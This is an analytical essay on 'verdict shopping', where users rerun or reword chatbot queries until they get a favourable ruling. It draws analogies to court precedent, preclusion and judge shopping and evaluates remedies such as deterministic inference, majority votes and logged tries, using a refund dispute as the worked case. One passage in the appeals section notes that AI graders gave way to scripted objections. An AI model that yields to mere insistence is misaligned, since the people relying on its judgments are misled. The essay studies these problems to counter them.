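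In the Eleventh Circuit, a three-judge panel must follow an earlier panel's decision until the Supreme Court or the full court overturns it. The rule has no exception for arguments that the earlier panel overlooked, so Deleon's lawyer couldn't reopen the question by finding a better argument. If earlier decisions conflict, the panel must follow the oldest line of cases. Only a holding, the ruling that decided a case, binds later panels. In 2023 a panel had remarked that it would be "a closer case" if a robber pointed a gun at someone behind a counter, took the money and left. Deleon did almost exactly that, but the remark wasn't a holding, so it didn't help him.

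The usual arguments for binding precedent are equality, predictability and restraint. Two people who commit the same robbery in Georgia and Florida should get the same increase, and their lawyers should be able to tell them in advance what it will be. A panel of three judges also shouldn't be able to replace the law with their own preferences. Precedent also removes a reason to try again. Federal appeals courts generally draw their panels at random, so without binding precedent each robber could hope that a different panel would read the phrase differently.

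None of this makes the settled answer more likely to be right. Suppose 70% of panels would read a phrase correctly. If every panel decided for itself, 30% of defendants would get the wrong reading. If the first panel binds the rest, there is a 30% chance that every defendant gets the wrong reading. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but the error is now bias instead of noise. A uniform error is easier to notice and can be corrected in one step, though the correction can take decades to come.

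In this case it took 31 years. The restraint increase raised Deleon's offence level from 20 to 22. For an offender with little or no criminal record, the guidelines recommend 33 to 41 months at level 20 and 41 to 51 at level 22. Courts in other regions weren't bound by the Eleventh Circuit, and about half of them refused to add the two levels for pointing a gun. Precedent had made sentences more alike within each region but not across regions.

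The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, settled the matter in *Amendment 832*, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The two levels now apply only if the robber restricted someone's movement "through physical contact or confinement". The Commission had found that pointing a gun at a victim could add anywhere from five to eight levels, because courts added five or six for the gun and then either zero or two for restraint. Pointing a gun at a particular victim now adds six, which lowers the total for some robbers and raises it for those who used to get five. A month before the change, an Eleventh Circuit (2025) panel still applied the 1994 test, but the robber in that case had held an employee in a chokehold, which should also count as restraint under the new wording.

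Rosenbaum wrote that she would have decided for Deleon if she were "writing on a clean slate". A model starts every new session with a clean slate, so it can't follow its own earlier verdicts, right or wrong, unless someone supplies them.

### Changing position openly

US federal agencies are freer than an appeal panel to reverse themselves, but they have to explain why. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to start treating a single swear word on television as indecent, after years of tolerating isolated ones. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on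 the old policy.

The Department of Labor failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades it had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it dropped the exemption with hardly any explanation, and the Court refused to defer to the new rule.

An agency therefore has to give reasons for the change as well as for the result. A model's two opposite replies about the headphones may each contain a good argument, but neither explains what was wrong with the other, because the model wrote each without seeing the other. An agency that decided like this would probably lose in court, even if it argued each decision well.

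Courts hold one another to a looser standard. The leading European case is *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), from the European Court of Human Rights. The Şahins' son died in a military transport plane crash in 2001. They claimed an extra pension that depended on whether his death was connected with the fight against terrorism. Turkey had separate ordinary and military administrative courts. The ordinary courts had ruled for families of others killed in the crash, but the military court ruled against the Şahins. The couple argued that such contradictory rulings violated their right to a fair trial.

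They lost by ten votes to seven. The majority held that some conflict between decisions is unavoidable in any system with many courts, and that people have no right to perfectly consistent case law. The court looks at whether there are "profound and long-standing differences" between decisions, whether national law provides a way to overcome them, and whether the courts have used it and with what effect.

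By that standard, one pair of contradictory replies from two chatbots would prove little. A model that contradicts itself is more like Romania's highest court in *Beian v. Romania (No. 1)* (2007), which had given conflicting rulings on whether men who did forced labour as conscripts qualified for certain benefits. The European court did find a violation in that case, because the court that should have settled the conflict was causing it. Nobody has the job of reconciling the verdicts a chatbot gives two strangers, and usually nobody knows that the verdicts conflict.

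### One hearing per dispute

Suppose the headphones customer sues the shop for the refund and loses. Once the judgment is final, claim preclusion stops the customer from suing the shop for that refund again. A better argument doesn't help if the customer could have made it the first time.

Issue preclusion covers a single question that may come up again in a different dispute. If the customer later sues the same shop over another late parcel, the first court's answer on whether posting or arrival counts may bind them both, but only if they argued the point in the first case and the judgment depended on it.

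Both rules mainly bind the people who took part in the first case. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), an aircraft enthusiast named Greg Herrick had asked the government for documents about a vintage plane, sued for them and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then asked for the same documents and sued with Herrick's lawyer. The lower courts dismissed Taylor's case because they held that Herrick had, in effect, already represented him. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since Taylor had never had the chance to argue his own case, but it left the lower courts to decide whether he was secretly acting for Herrick. So a loser can sometimes get a second attempt through a friend, even when the courts record every party's name.

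Preclusion can also magnify a lucky result. The law professor Brainerd Currie imagined a railway accident in which 50 passengers sue one after another. The railway wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. If that loss settled the question of fault, passengers 27 to 50 would win automatically, on the strength of the one verdict that disagreed with all the others. If each passenger had an independent 10% chance of winning, about 5 of the 50 would win without such a rule. With it, the expected number is 50 minus the average number of losses before the first win, which comes to about 41:

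50 − Σ 0.9^i ≈ 41, for i from 1 to 50

In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new plaintiffs rely on a defendant's earlier loss in some cases, but told trial judges to refuse where this would be unfair, for example because the defendant had won other cases on the same question. Judges can do this because court records include the verdicts that went the other way. A shop that shows a mediator one favourable reply from a chatbot is in the position of passenger 27, but the mediator has no record of any earlier replies that went against the shop.

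Preclusion generally doesn't apply to requests made in the middle of a case, such as an application to postpone a hearing, because it requires a final judgment. Without another rule, a party refused by one judge could make the same application to another. California's Code of Civil Procedure therefore allows a second application for the same order only if there are new or different facts, circumstances or law. The applicant must also state under oath what they asked for before, when, which judge they asked and what that judge decided. Anyone who breaks the rule can be punished for contempt of court.

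Federal law has a similar requirement for wiretap applications, which the target can't oppose. Investigators may apply more than once, but they must tell the judge about every earlier application they know of that involved the same people or places, and how each judge ruled.

The Supreme Court's own rules are more relaxed. If one justice refuses an urgent application, the party may generally take it to another, though under the rules a renewed application "is not favored". In practice the second justice usually refers it to the full Court, so the party cannot keep looking for a sympathetic justice.

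### Choosing the court

A plaintiff who hasn't lost yet can look for the most favorable court. Harry Tompkins lost an arm in Pennsylvania when something sticking out of a passing train hit him as he walked beside the track. Pennsylvania's courts would probably have treated him as a trespasser, to whom the railway owed very little care. He sued in a federal court in New York instead. At the time, federal courts applied their own general law to such disputes, and a jury awarded him $30,000.

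The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), which requires federal courts to apply state law in disputes of this kind. The Court cited the case of a Kentucky taxi company that had dissolved itself and reincorporated in Tennessee so that it could sue a Kentucky rival in federal court. The company won on a contract that Kentucky's courts wouldn't have enforced. In a later case, the Court said that *Erie* aimed both to discourage forum shopping (the search for the most favourable court) and to avoid applying the law unfairly.

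*Erie* left people free to choose a federal court but gave them less to gain from it, by bringing the law applied in federal and state courts closer together. People can still gain a lot by choosing between models in some disputes. GPT-5 always advised breaking a profitable contract, and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. A rule like *Erie* couldn't work there until someone decided which view of contracts both models should apply.

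Some forum shopping remains normal. According to *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026), every litigant does it, and defendants can respond, for example by moving a case from state to federal court. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville note that supporters of forum shopping see benefits in courts competing for cases, including better access for litigants. They also write that the debate has overlooked people who can't choose their court and have to wait longer because other people's cases have crowded it.

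### Choosing the judge

Some plaintiffs in the United States can choose the individual judge as well as the court. Most of the 94 federal district courts assign cases at random, but some districts are split into divisions and assign each case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff filed it. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that if a division has only one judge, filing there amounts to selecting that judge. The Brennan Center compares ordinary forum shopping to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to a prosecutor putting jurors on the panel.

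A well-known example is the lawsuit against the government's approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. Senate Democrats, who wanted stricter rules, pointed out that the plaintiffs could have sued in any federal district. The plaintiffs chose Amarillo, Texas, where they could expect Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk to hear the case.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck counted 28 lawsuits that Texas had filed against the Biden administration by September 2022. Casady (2022) reports that Texas filed 20 of them in its own federal districts, and 19 of those went to judges appointed by Republican presidents. If 70% of the available judges were Republican appointees and each suit were assigned independently at random, there would be only about a 0.8% chance of at least 19 of the 20 going to Republican appointees, so random assignment is a poor explanation for the pattern, even in a conservative state.

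*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* finds that plaintiffs look for convenient procedures as well as for a judge who shares their opinions. Patent owners have sued in Waco and Marshall, two small Texas cities, because the judges there ran their cases in ways that pressured defendants to settle. Users of AI models can similarly choose a protocol that suits them.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body for the federal courts, tried to stop the most consequential judge shopping. Under its policy, district courts "should" randomly assign civil suits that seek to block or require a state law or policy statewide, or a federal one nationwide, among all the judges in the district. The usual argument for a local judge, that people want a nearby court to hear their dispute, is weaker when the ruling affects the whole country.

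*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) also addresses a way around the policy, in which a plaintiff files a modest local claim, gets the desired judge, and then amends the claim to ask for a nationwide order. It suggests that the judge return the case for random assignment if the plaintiff does this within thirty days or before the case has made significant progress. But it also says courts should not view the policy as impairing their authority or discretion over assignments.

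Republicans objected immediately. Senator Mitch McConnell called the guidance "half-baked", according to the Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts’ anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024). The ABA Journal reported that within days the Conference clarified that the guidance was a recommendation, not a rule. Before the end of the month, the judges of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, met and decided to change nothing. In a letter to the Senate's majority leader, their chief judge, Godbey (2024), cited the wide latitude that federal law gives each court. He added that jury trials would still have to take place in the division where the plaintiff filed, so judges from elsewhere in the district would have to travel. The travel matters little for the suits that the policy covers, because a judge normally decides without a jury whether to block a government policy.

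More than two years later, the district still assigns cases by division. KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) features the New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz, who found that the Justice Department increasingly files there too. He observes that the Trump administration complains about the power of single judges when it loses elsewhere, but not when it wins in North Texas.

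Daniel and Alex Klerman studied lawsuits over immigration policy under Biden and Trump and found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservatives shopped for judges (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping*, 2026). The Brennan Center attributes part of this difference to opportunity, because conservative judges run most single-judge divisions.

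Liberals have also tried to avoid particular judges. In 2022, lawyers challenging Alabama's ban on gender-related medical treatment for minors dropped two suits after the court assigned them to a judge they didn't want, and some of the lawyers soon filed a new one. Three federal judges later found that several of the lawyers had tried to manipulate the assignment. Random assignment alone can't prevent this, since a plaintiff who can withdraw freely can keep refiling until a sympathetic judge is assigned. If a fifth of judges are sympathetic, a plaintiff has a 67% chance of getting at least one of them in five assignments. Federal procedure limits this by generally treating a plaintiff's second voluntary dismissal of the same claim as a loss.

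The Klermans' limited evidence suggests that neither the 2024 policy nor *Trump v. CASA* (2025) has curbed judge shopping. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court restricted orders that block a policy nationwide. This should have reduced the benefit of choosing a judge, much as *Erie* reduced the benefit of choosing federal court. But plaintiffs can still seek broad relief in other ways, such as class actions.

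Both parties are proposing stronger measures. Miller (2026), in *GOP senator unveils BOASBERG Act to stop 'rogue' judges*, reported in July that the Republican senator Eric Schmitt planned a bill to require random assignment. The court observers in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* don't expect a Republican senator's bill on the subject to change much. The Klermans recommend assigning cases of national importance at random among judges nationwide, which would also remove the choice of region. By contrast, *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* expresses doubt that anyone can stop judge shopping and suggests giving both sides some ability to choose.

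### Drawing a judge and tossing a coin

Supporters of random assignment want chance to decide which judge hears a case, and the choice of judge may decide the outcome. Yet James Shull, a judge in Virginia, lost his job after he tossed a coin in the courtroom to decide which of two parents would have their child for the better part of the Christmas holiday. Courthouse News reports that Shull said he had wanted to encourage the parents to settle and to show them that his ruling "would be as random as a coin toss".

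Virginia's Supreme Court unanimously removed a judge in 2007, partly for deciding a case by coin toss. According to the Associated Press' *Judge Removed for Deciding Case With Coin Toss* (2015), he had also ordered a woman to drop her pants to show an injury, so his removal doesn't prove that a judge would lose office for a coin toss alone. But in *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009), Samaha ranks deciding a case by coin among the most serious kinds of judicial misconduct, and finds it odd that most courts nevertheless assign cases by lottery. Because judges differ in ability and ideology, assigning them by lottery also randomises some of the outcomes.

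The odds don't explain the difference. Suppose six of a court's ten judges would give the mother the Christmas visit. If the court assigns the case to one of the ten at random, she has a 60% chance of getting the visit. She has the same chance if a single judge decides by drawing a ball from a bag with six white balls for her and four black ones for the father. Before the draw, neither parent has any reason to prefer either method.

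A judge may be picked by lottery, but still has to listen to both parents, decide the case on reasons, and state them. If the judge wrongly believed that the father would be working over Christmas, the father can point this out and appeal. If the case were decided by drawing a ball from a bag, there would be no such mistake to find. Giving reasons also commits the judge to some extent, since a judge who relies on the long drive to the father's house should give weight to a similar drive in the next case.

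A lottery also prevents the parties, and any official who might want to influence the choice, from picking the judge. Samaha argues, among other defences, that a lottery fairly distributes good judges, who are scarce. Appeals reduce the lottery's effects, because the losing party has at least a small chance of reaching a supreme court whose judges all hear cases together.

*Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* objects that winning in the federal appeals courts depends too much on which three judges hear the case. But some unpredictability would remain under any system. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a game-theory model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial, so rulings can look like coin tosses even in a healthy legal system. A parent who loses such a case can still ask why, and Shull's parents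 could not get an answer.

Models are hard to classify because they give reasons, yet chance can still decide the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared them to Shull, but they are closer to a judge who tosses a coin in private and then writes a competent opinion for the winner. The reasons can be challenged, but they may not explain the result.

One could also see each session as a random draw from a pool of judges with different views. The comparison is more plausible if a court clerk runs the model once, on a date and with settings that neither party chose, and keeps the reply. It fails when a party can repeat the draw in private until it gets the reply it wants, because judges would not be randomly assigned if plaintiffs could do the same.

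### Appealing and simply trying again

Courts let a losing party appeal, but the party has to say what the lower court got wrong. Deleon did this twice. The trial court first sentenced him to 240 months as a career offender. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit threw out that sentence because career-offender status required a crime of violence, and his kind of robbery did not legally count as one. His new sentence was 135 months. In his second appeal, in 2024, he challenged the increase for physical restraint and lost.

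In US federal courts, an appellant's brief must set out the issues and support its arguments with legal authorities and references to the record. The other side can reply. Appeal judges normally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but they decide questions of law afresh, so appealing a close legal question is something like asking again. However, the appeal has a deadline, and its result binds both sides, including the appellant.

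Suppose a chatbot favours the shop in 30% of sessions, and one in ten of its replies against the shop contains a mistake that changed the verdict. If the shop can ask only for such mistakes to be corrected, its chance of a favourable verdict rises to 37% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). If it can instead ask once more without giving a reason, its chance rises to 51% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3).

A user can do something similar to an appeal within a single conversation. If the shop replies that the chatbot overlooked a clause defining a return as the arrival of the goods, it points to an error that the customer can check against the terms, which it doesn't do by pasting the original question into a new session. But models are bad at telling a real error from insistence, as the AI graders that gave way to scripted objections showed. In an appeal, someone other than the objecting party has to judge whether the mistake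 is real, and a chatbot that gives way too easily doesn't provide that check.

### Disputes without a docket

Most of these rules depend on the docket, a court's official record of its cases, which lets a clerk look up whether the customer has sued this shop before. A chatbot company may keep its users' conversations, but it usually can't tell that two accounts are asking about the same headphones, or which side each user is on. The customer can also open a second account, use another company's model or ask a friend. The Supreme Court found it hard to decide what to do about Herrick's friend even though it knew both men's names.

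A more basic problem with applying preclusion is that a chatbot's reply isn't a judgment. It doesn't order anyone to pay or end the dispute, so there is no point after which asking again becomes improper. The shop and the customer could create such a point by agreeing in advance to accept a single reply, as parties to an arbitration agree to accept an award. Without that agreement, each can ask as often as they like, but it is harmful to show someone else one of several replies as if it were the only one.

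The rules on repeat applications suit this problem better because they put the duty on the person who presents the request. A judge could require a lawyer who files a model's reply to swear how many times they asked, which models and wordings they tried, and what replies they got. The judge wouldn't need the chatbot company's records to do this, and the lawyer would risk punishment for lying. A private quarrel carries no such penalty, but the customer can still ask the shop for the same list and draw conclusions from a refusal.

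Random assignment can also be applied to AI models, if someone other than the parties chooses the model and runs it. The Texas judges' response to the 2024 policy is a reason not to make this voluntary, since the court that attracted the most attention for judge shopping was free to decline and did. Any sworn statement about how many times the question was asked would need to cover everyone on the client's side. Otherwise, a lawyer whose client had already asked it forty times could truthfully swear to having asked only once.

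## Remedies tested on one refund dispute

The chatbot in the earlier headphones examples favoured the customer more often than the shop. Suppose the two sides now use one that favours the customer in 30% of sessions and the shop in 70%. A customer who asks once has a 30% chance of a favourable reply, while one who asks five times and shows only the best reply has an 83% chance. A remedy for verdict shopping should close that gap. Each remedy below does so but has a drawback.

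### Making the reply repeatable

The company that runs the chatbot could make identical text always produce an identical reply. Setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough, because the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Batch-invariant computation, which Thinking Machines published in September 2025, keeps that order the same for every batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sum of four numbers. If a request arrives alone, two processing units share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, each unit handles whole requests, so one unit adds all four numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two totals differ in their last digits. A batch-invariant program always groups the numbers the same way, even when another grouping would be faster.

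*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test of batch-invariant computation in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary computation, the model produced 80 different texts. They all matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 replies were identical.

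It is also slower. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the company's first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, open-source software for running models. Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in how much text a server can produce.

One request for a repeatable reply can slow down every other request in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use a slower method, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates text the fast way, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and discards any tokens that don't match. Only requests that need a repeatable reply are checked, and more than half of those needed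 no correction. Zhao and colleagues instead pad the batches to a fixed size while the model writes, which produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant computation did.

Slowness is therefore a weak objection for a service that decides refund disputes, since each dispute needs only a page or two of text. The more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only one setup. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes of hardware or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can change replies even when the software always picks the top-scoring token. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the software that schedules requests and stores partial results must also supply the same input each time. So if the shop reruns the customer's question a year later and gets a different reply,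 the customer may still have been honest.

vLLM is another widely used program for running models. As of November 2026, *Batch Invariance*, its documentation for the feature, still described it as being in beta. Users of commercial chatbots can't switch the feature on themselves.

Even on a perfectly repeatable system, the reply may change if the customer rewrites "I posted the headphones back on day 29" as "On day 29 I posted the headphones back". In Meta's test of graders, a string of random characters caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.5, which suggests that such edits can work much like new draws. SGLang also lets users set a seed, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above 0. A customer who can choose the seed can try 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and has the same 83% chance as before. The winning reply will pass a check, because anyone who enters the same seed will get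 it too.

Fixing the output can also make the model repeat a verdict it would usually not give. Suppose the model has four ways to open its reply. One has a probability of 30% and always leads to a verdict for the customer. The others have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20% and always lead to a verdict for the shop. At temperature 0 the software picks the 30% opening every time, so the customer always wins, although 70% of ordinary sessions would favour the shop. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to fixed output for this reason, saying that it selects "one fragile path" and hides the rest of the model's behaviour. A mediator who gets the same reply ten times could easily conclude that the question isn't close.

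### Taking a vote

A service could instead run the model several times and report the verdict of the majority. If each run favours the customer with probability p, the chance that a majority of n runs does so, for odd n, is

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs favour the customer. With p = 0.3 and five runs, the terms for three, four and five favourable runs are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%. The table gives this chance for one vote and, after the slash, the chance of at least one favourable result if the customer can repeat the whole vote up to five times.

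| Chance per run | Single reply | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% / 83% | 16% / 59% | 2.6% / 12.5% |
| 45% | 45% / 95% | 41% / 93% | 32% / 86% |
| 50% | 50% / 97% | 50% / 97% | 50% / 97% |

If a single run favors the customer 30% of the time, the customer would need an average of 38 majority votes of 21 runs each, or nearly 800 replies, to win once. At 45%, a customer who tries five votes still has an 86% chance of winning at least one. At 50%, adding runs makes no difference, because a majority of any odd number of runs is as unpredictable as a single run. Voting therefore gives the least protection in the closest disputes, where resampling works best.

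Yagubyan estimated how many runs a vote needs by drawing random subsets from the 50 runs of each grading task. On average, 11 runs were enough to reproduce the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability, but unstable tasks needed 15. The formula gives a similar result, with a majority of 15 returning the usual verdict 95% of the time when p is 0.3. But as with Wang and Wang's labels, voting increases errors where the model's usual verdict is wrong.

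Voting also increases the reward for rewording. Suppose a skilful retelling raises the customer's chance per run from 30% to 60%. This doubles the chance of winning on a single reply, but raises the chance of winning a majority of 21 from 2.6% to 83%. Voting removes most of the luck, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the wording puts the chance per run above 50%. This is a practical concern, because the majority verdicts of Yagubyan's graders sometimes changed with the instructions.

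The service also has to fix the number of runs before the first one. Suppose the customer can add runs indefinitely and stop as soon as the favourable replies outnumber the others. Let r be the chance of ever getting ahead. Either the first run is favourable, or it isn't and the customer then has to gain two places, one after the other:

r = p + (1 − p) r²

For p below one half, the solution is r = p / (1 − p). With p = 0.3, the customer gets ahead at some point 43% of the time, compared with a 30% chance from a single reply. At p = 0.5, the customer is certain to get ahead eventually.

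### Reporting the split

A vote of 14 to 6 and one of 20 to 0 produce the same verdict, but a mediator would want to know which it was. The service could report the split: "Of 20 runs, 14 favoured the shop and 6 the customer."

This makes shopping for a verdict much less rewarding. With 20 runs per report, the share of verdicts for the customer has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A customer who orders five reports and shows the best can expect about 42% of its verdicts to be for the customer, so the majority still favours the shop. With 100 runs per report, the best of five would have about 35%. The customer could get a favourable reply far more easily from a service that reported one verdict at a time.

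Repeating one question to one model measures only part of the variation. A broader test would also vary the model, the wording and the simulated point of view, and report how much each affects the verdict. Asking three models four versions of the question, five times each, would produce 60 replies. If the three models favoured the customer in 5%, 30% and 70% of sessions, the average would be 35%, but the finding that the answer depends mainly on the model would be more useful.

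Whoever chooses the sample can influence the result. Leaving out the first model raises the average to 50%, and the customer could defend the omission by calling that model an outlier. The models may also share errors because they learned from similar texts, so close agreement among them doesn't show that they are right. A 30% share of runs doesn't mean that the customer has a 30% chance of winning in court or that 30% of people would take the customer's side. The two sides might still use it as a starting point for a settlement, such as a 30% refund, but only if both agree to do so.

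The standard chat window shows one answer at a time. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that it hides how much outputs vary and makes them hard to compare. They describe open-source interfaces that run a question many times, save every output and display the results together. With such a tool, Judge Newsom could have run his 30-query experiment on "physically restrained" faster and kept a better record.

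Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, where a single answer is least reliable. They cite an ethnographic study of a Chinese court in which judges reached a decision first and then asked a model to justify it. An archive would show whether such a judge had received and ignored replies for the other side. But it would miss any runs made outside it, such as when a judge or customer tried the question on a phone first.

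A reply can also present both readings without repeated runs. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, suggest interfaces that display several interpretations side by side, give a short reason for each, and show where they differ. In the headphones dispute, one column would show the reading that the customer met the deadline by posting the parcel, and the other the reading that the shop had to receive it by day 30. Users could still switch to a single best guess after seeing both.

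They also describe a content moderation system that tests each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to human policymakers, since the policy may need clarifying. A refund service could do the same with the shop's terms. Suppose it uses five paraphrases and each gives an independent 30% chance of a verdict for the customer. All five verdicts will be for the customer in only 0.2% of such cases and for the shop in 17%, so a person would decide the other 83%.

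That is a strong defence against shopping for a verdict, but it requires a lot of human work. Even in a clear dispute where each run has only a 2% chance of an unusual verdict, about 10% of cases would go to a person. The customer, who has a weak position with the model, might also welcome a referral because a sympathetic employee could be easier to persuade. The paraphrases must also preserve the gap in the terms, since changing "within 30 days" to "posted within 30 days" would settle the dispute before the model considered it.

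### Registering the question and logging the tries

Requiring the customer to register the question before asking it would expose some shopping for favorable verdicts. The time-stamped entry would give the exact wording, the model, the settings and the number of runs. Showing a reply to a different question, or the best of five replies when the entry specified one run, would contradict the entry.

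However, the customer can try ten wordings in private, register the one that did best, and then truthfully report the single registered run. Repeatable output makes this worse, because the customer already knows exactly what the registered reply will be. One solution is to pick the seed after registration, from a public random draw that neither side controls. The customer can then learn only the odds for each wording in advance. They could still pick a wording with a 60% chance of success over one with 30%, so the shop would need to approve the text, or a neutral person would have to write it.

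A log of every try would show the mediator the verdicts that the customer could otherwise hide. If it listed four verdicts for the shop before the one for the customer, the mediator could infer that the chatbot probably leans towards the shop.

Chatbot companies could attach a receipt to each reply, stating how many times the account had asked the question before. To protect privacy, the receipt could include a hash instead of the question's text. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but reconstructing a long message from its code is normally impractical. The shop could check that the customer had sent a particular question five times without reading the customer's other conversations.

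Changing one comma produces a different hash, so a customer who rewords the question for each of five tries would get five receipts that each record one try. To catch this, the company would have to compare the messages' meanings, which is difficult because many honest disputes resemble one another. Suppose it has stored 10,000 refund disputes, and its matching program mistakes two different disputes for the same one once in 10,000 comparisons. A new customer would then have a 63% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.9999^10,000), so the company could wrongly accuse most new customers of shopping for a verdict.

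A service that decides refunds can require an order number, which identifies a dispute far more reliably than its wording. A general chatbot can't require one because people also ask it about disputes that have no order number, and they leave out whatever details they like. Its provider would also have to verify users' identities to stop someone from asking again through a second account, and even then a friend could ask for them. Many people would reasonably prefer to allow some undetected retries than have a company check their identity and track every dispute they describe.

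### One binding reply

The customer and the shop could agree that one reply will settle the matter. The customer then has a 30% chance of winning, however many other replies he or she collects. The agreement has the same effect as preclusion in court, and it doesn't require a log of private chats or a program that recognises reworded disputes.

Both sides need to agree to this remedy before either knows the odds, and the obvious time is when the customer buys the headphones. If they wait until the parcel is late, both can try the chatbot privately first. The shop will find that it wins 70% of the time and accept, while the customer will see the same odds and refuse. But agreeing at the time of purchase has its own problem. The shop writes the terms of sale, so it could test models in advance and name one that favours customers in only 5% of sessions for all future disputes.

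A neutral body could instead choose the model at random, as courts do when assigning judges. If it drew from three models that favour the customer in 5%, 30% and 70% of sessions, the customer would have a 35% chance of winning, and neither side could improve its odds by testing the models. The body would also need to fix the format of the two accounts, because wording the request differently can change the verdict.

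A binding reply will sometimes contain a clear mistake, such as a wrong date, so the losing side would need some form of appeal. But in a dispute over a pair of headphones, paying a person to review the appeal could cost more than the refund.

### Using earlier verdicts as precedents

If the service runs a new session for each customer, two customers with identical disputes will get different verdicts 42% of the time. The service could store the first verdict and its reasons, and include them in the input whenever a similar case arrives.

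Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose something similar for moderation. The model would compare a new post with a curated set of examples and identify which it resembles more, instead of applying an abstract definition of hate speech. For refunds, it might compare a parcel posted on day 29 with one that an earlier customer posted on day 31. Evidence on whether models would follow such examples is mixed. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions in the simulated war crimes appeal, but Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents made little difference.

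If the models do follow precedents, the first case matters much more. A verdict from a single session has a 30% chance of establishing the customer's reading for everyone, and taking the majority verdict of 21 sessions reduces that to 2.6%. The shop can also choose which case comes first. It could quietly refund customers with sympathetic stories, such as a delay caused by a postal strike, and let the service decide the claim of someone who simply forgot. The resulting precedent would count against the next person with a good excuse.

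Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the wider danger "interpretive lock-in", in which an early reading hardens into the default. They point out that courts can limit it, for example by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to decide it yet. A refund service could do something similar by recording that its verdict applies only to parcels posted between days 25 and 30, and by letting a person reopen it. But the details that distinguish one case from another can also identify the customer, so the service would have to remove some of the facts that make a precedent useful.

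### Clearer rules and more consistent training

The easiest remedy is for the shop to replace "within 30 days" with "posted within 30 days" before any dispute starts. This wouldn't help the present customer, and some cases would stay unclear, such as a parcel that a courier failed to collect on day 30. But it would remove the question on which the model's verdicts currently differ.

Not every disagreement has such a simple fix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. The study proposed rewriting the principles until the disagreement disappeared, or restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that people disagree about humanity's benefit too, so anyone who wrote a version on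 which all models agree would have picked a side without telling anyone.

Developers could also train a model to give the same verdict on every paraphrase of a dispute. If this reduced the customer's chance from 30% to 1% under any wording, the customer would win within five tries only 5% of the time. Of the single-model remedies, this one best addresses rewording. But training that rewards only agreement would give the same reward to a model that favoured the customer 99% of the time. The developers would need some other reason to prefer one reading, and a contested question has no answer key to provide it. The customer could also switch to a model whose developers had settled on the opposite reading.

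### What a single fixed verdict can cost

One objection to all these ways of making verdicts more uniform is that uniformity can do harm. An applicant turned down by one employer for an odd reason can try another, but if every employer uses the same screening system, the applicant is turned down everywhere for that same reason. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, call this systemic exclusion, and note that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used one vendor's hiring tools.

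Suppose each of ten employers accepts 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent and every applicant has the same chance, all ten will reject only 2.8% of applicants (0.7^10). If all ten use one fixed system, they will all reject the same 70%. Each employer accepts the same share in both cases, and a test of any single employer would not detect the difference.

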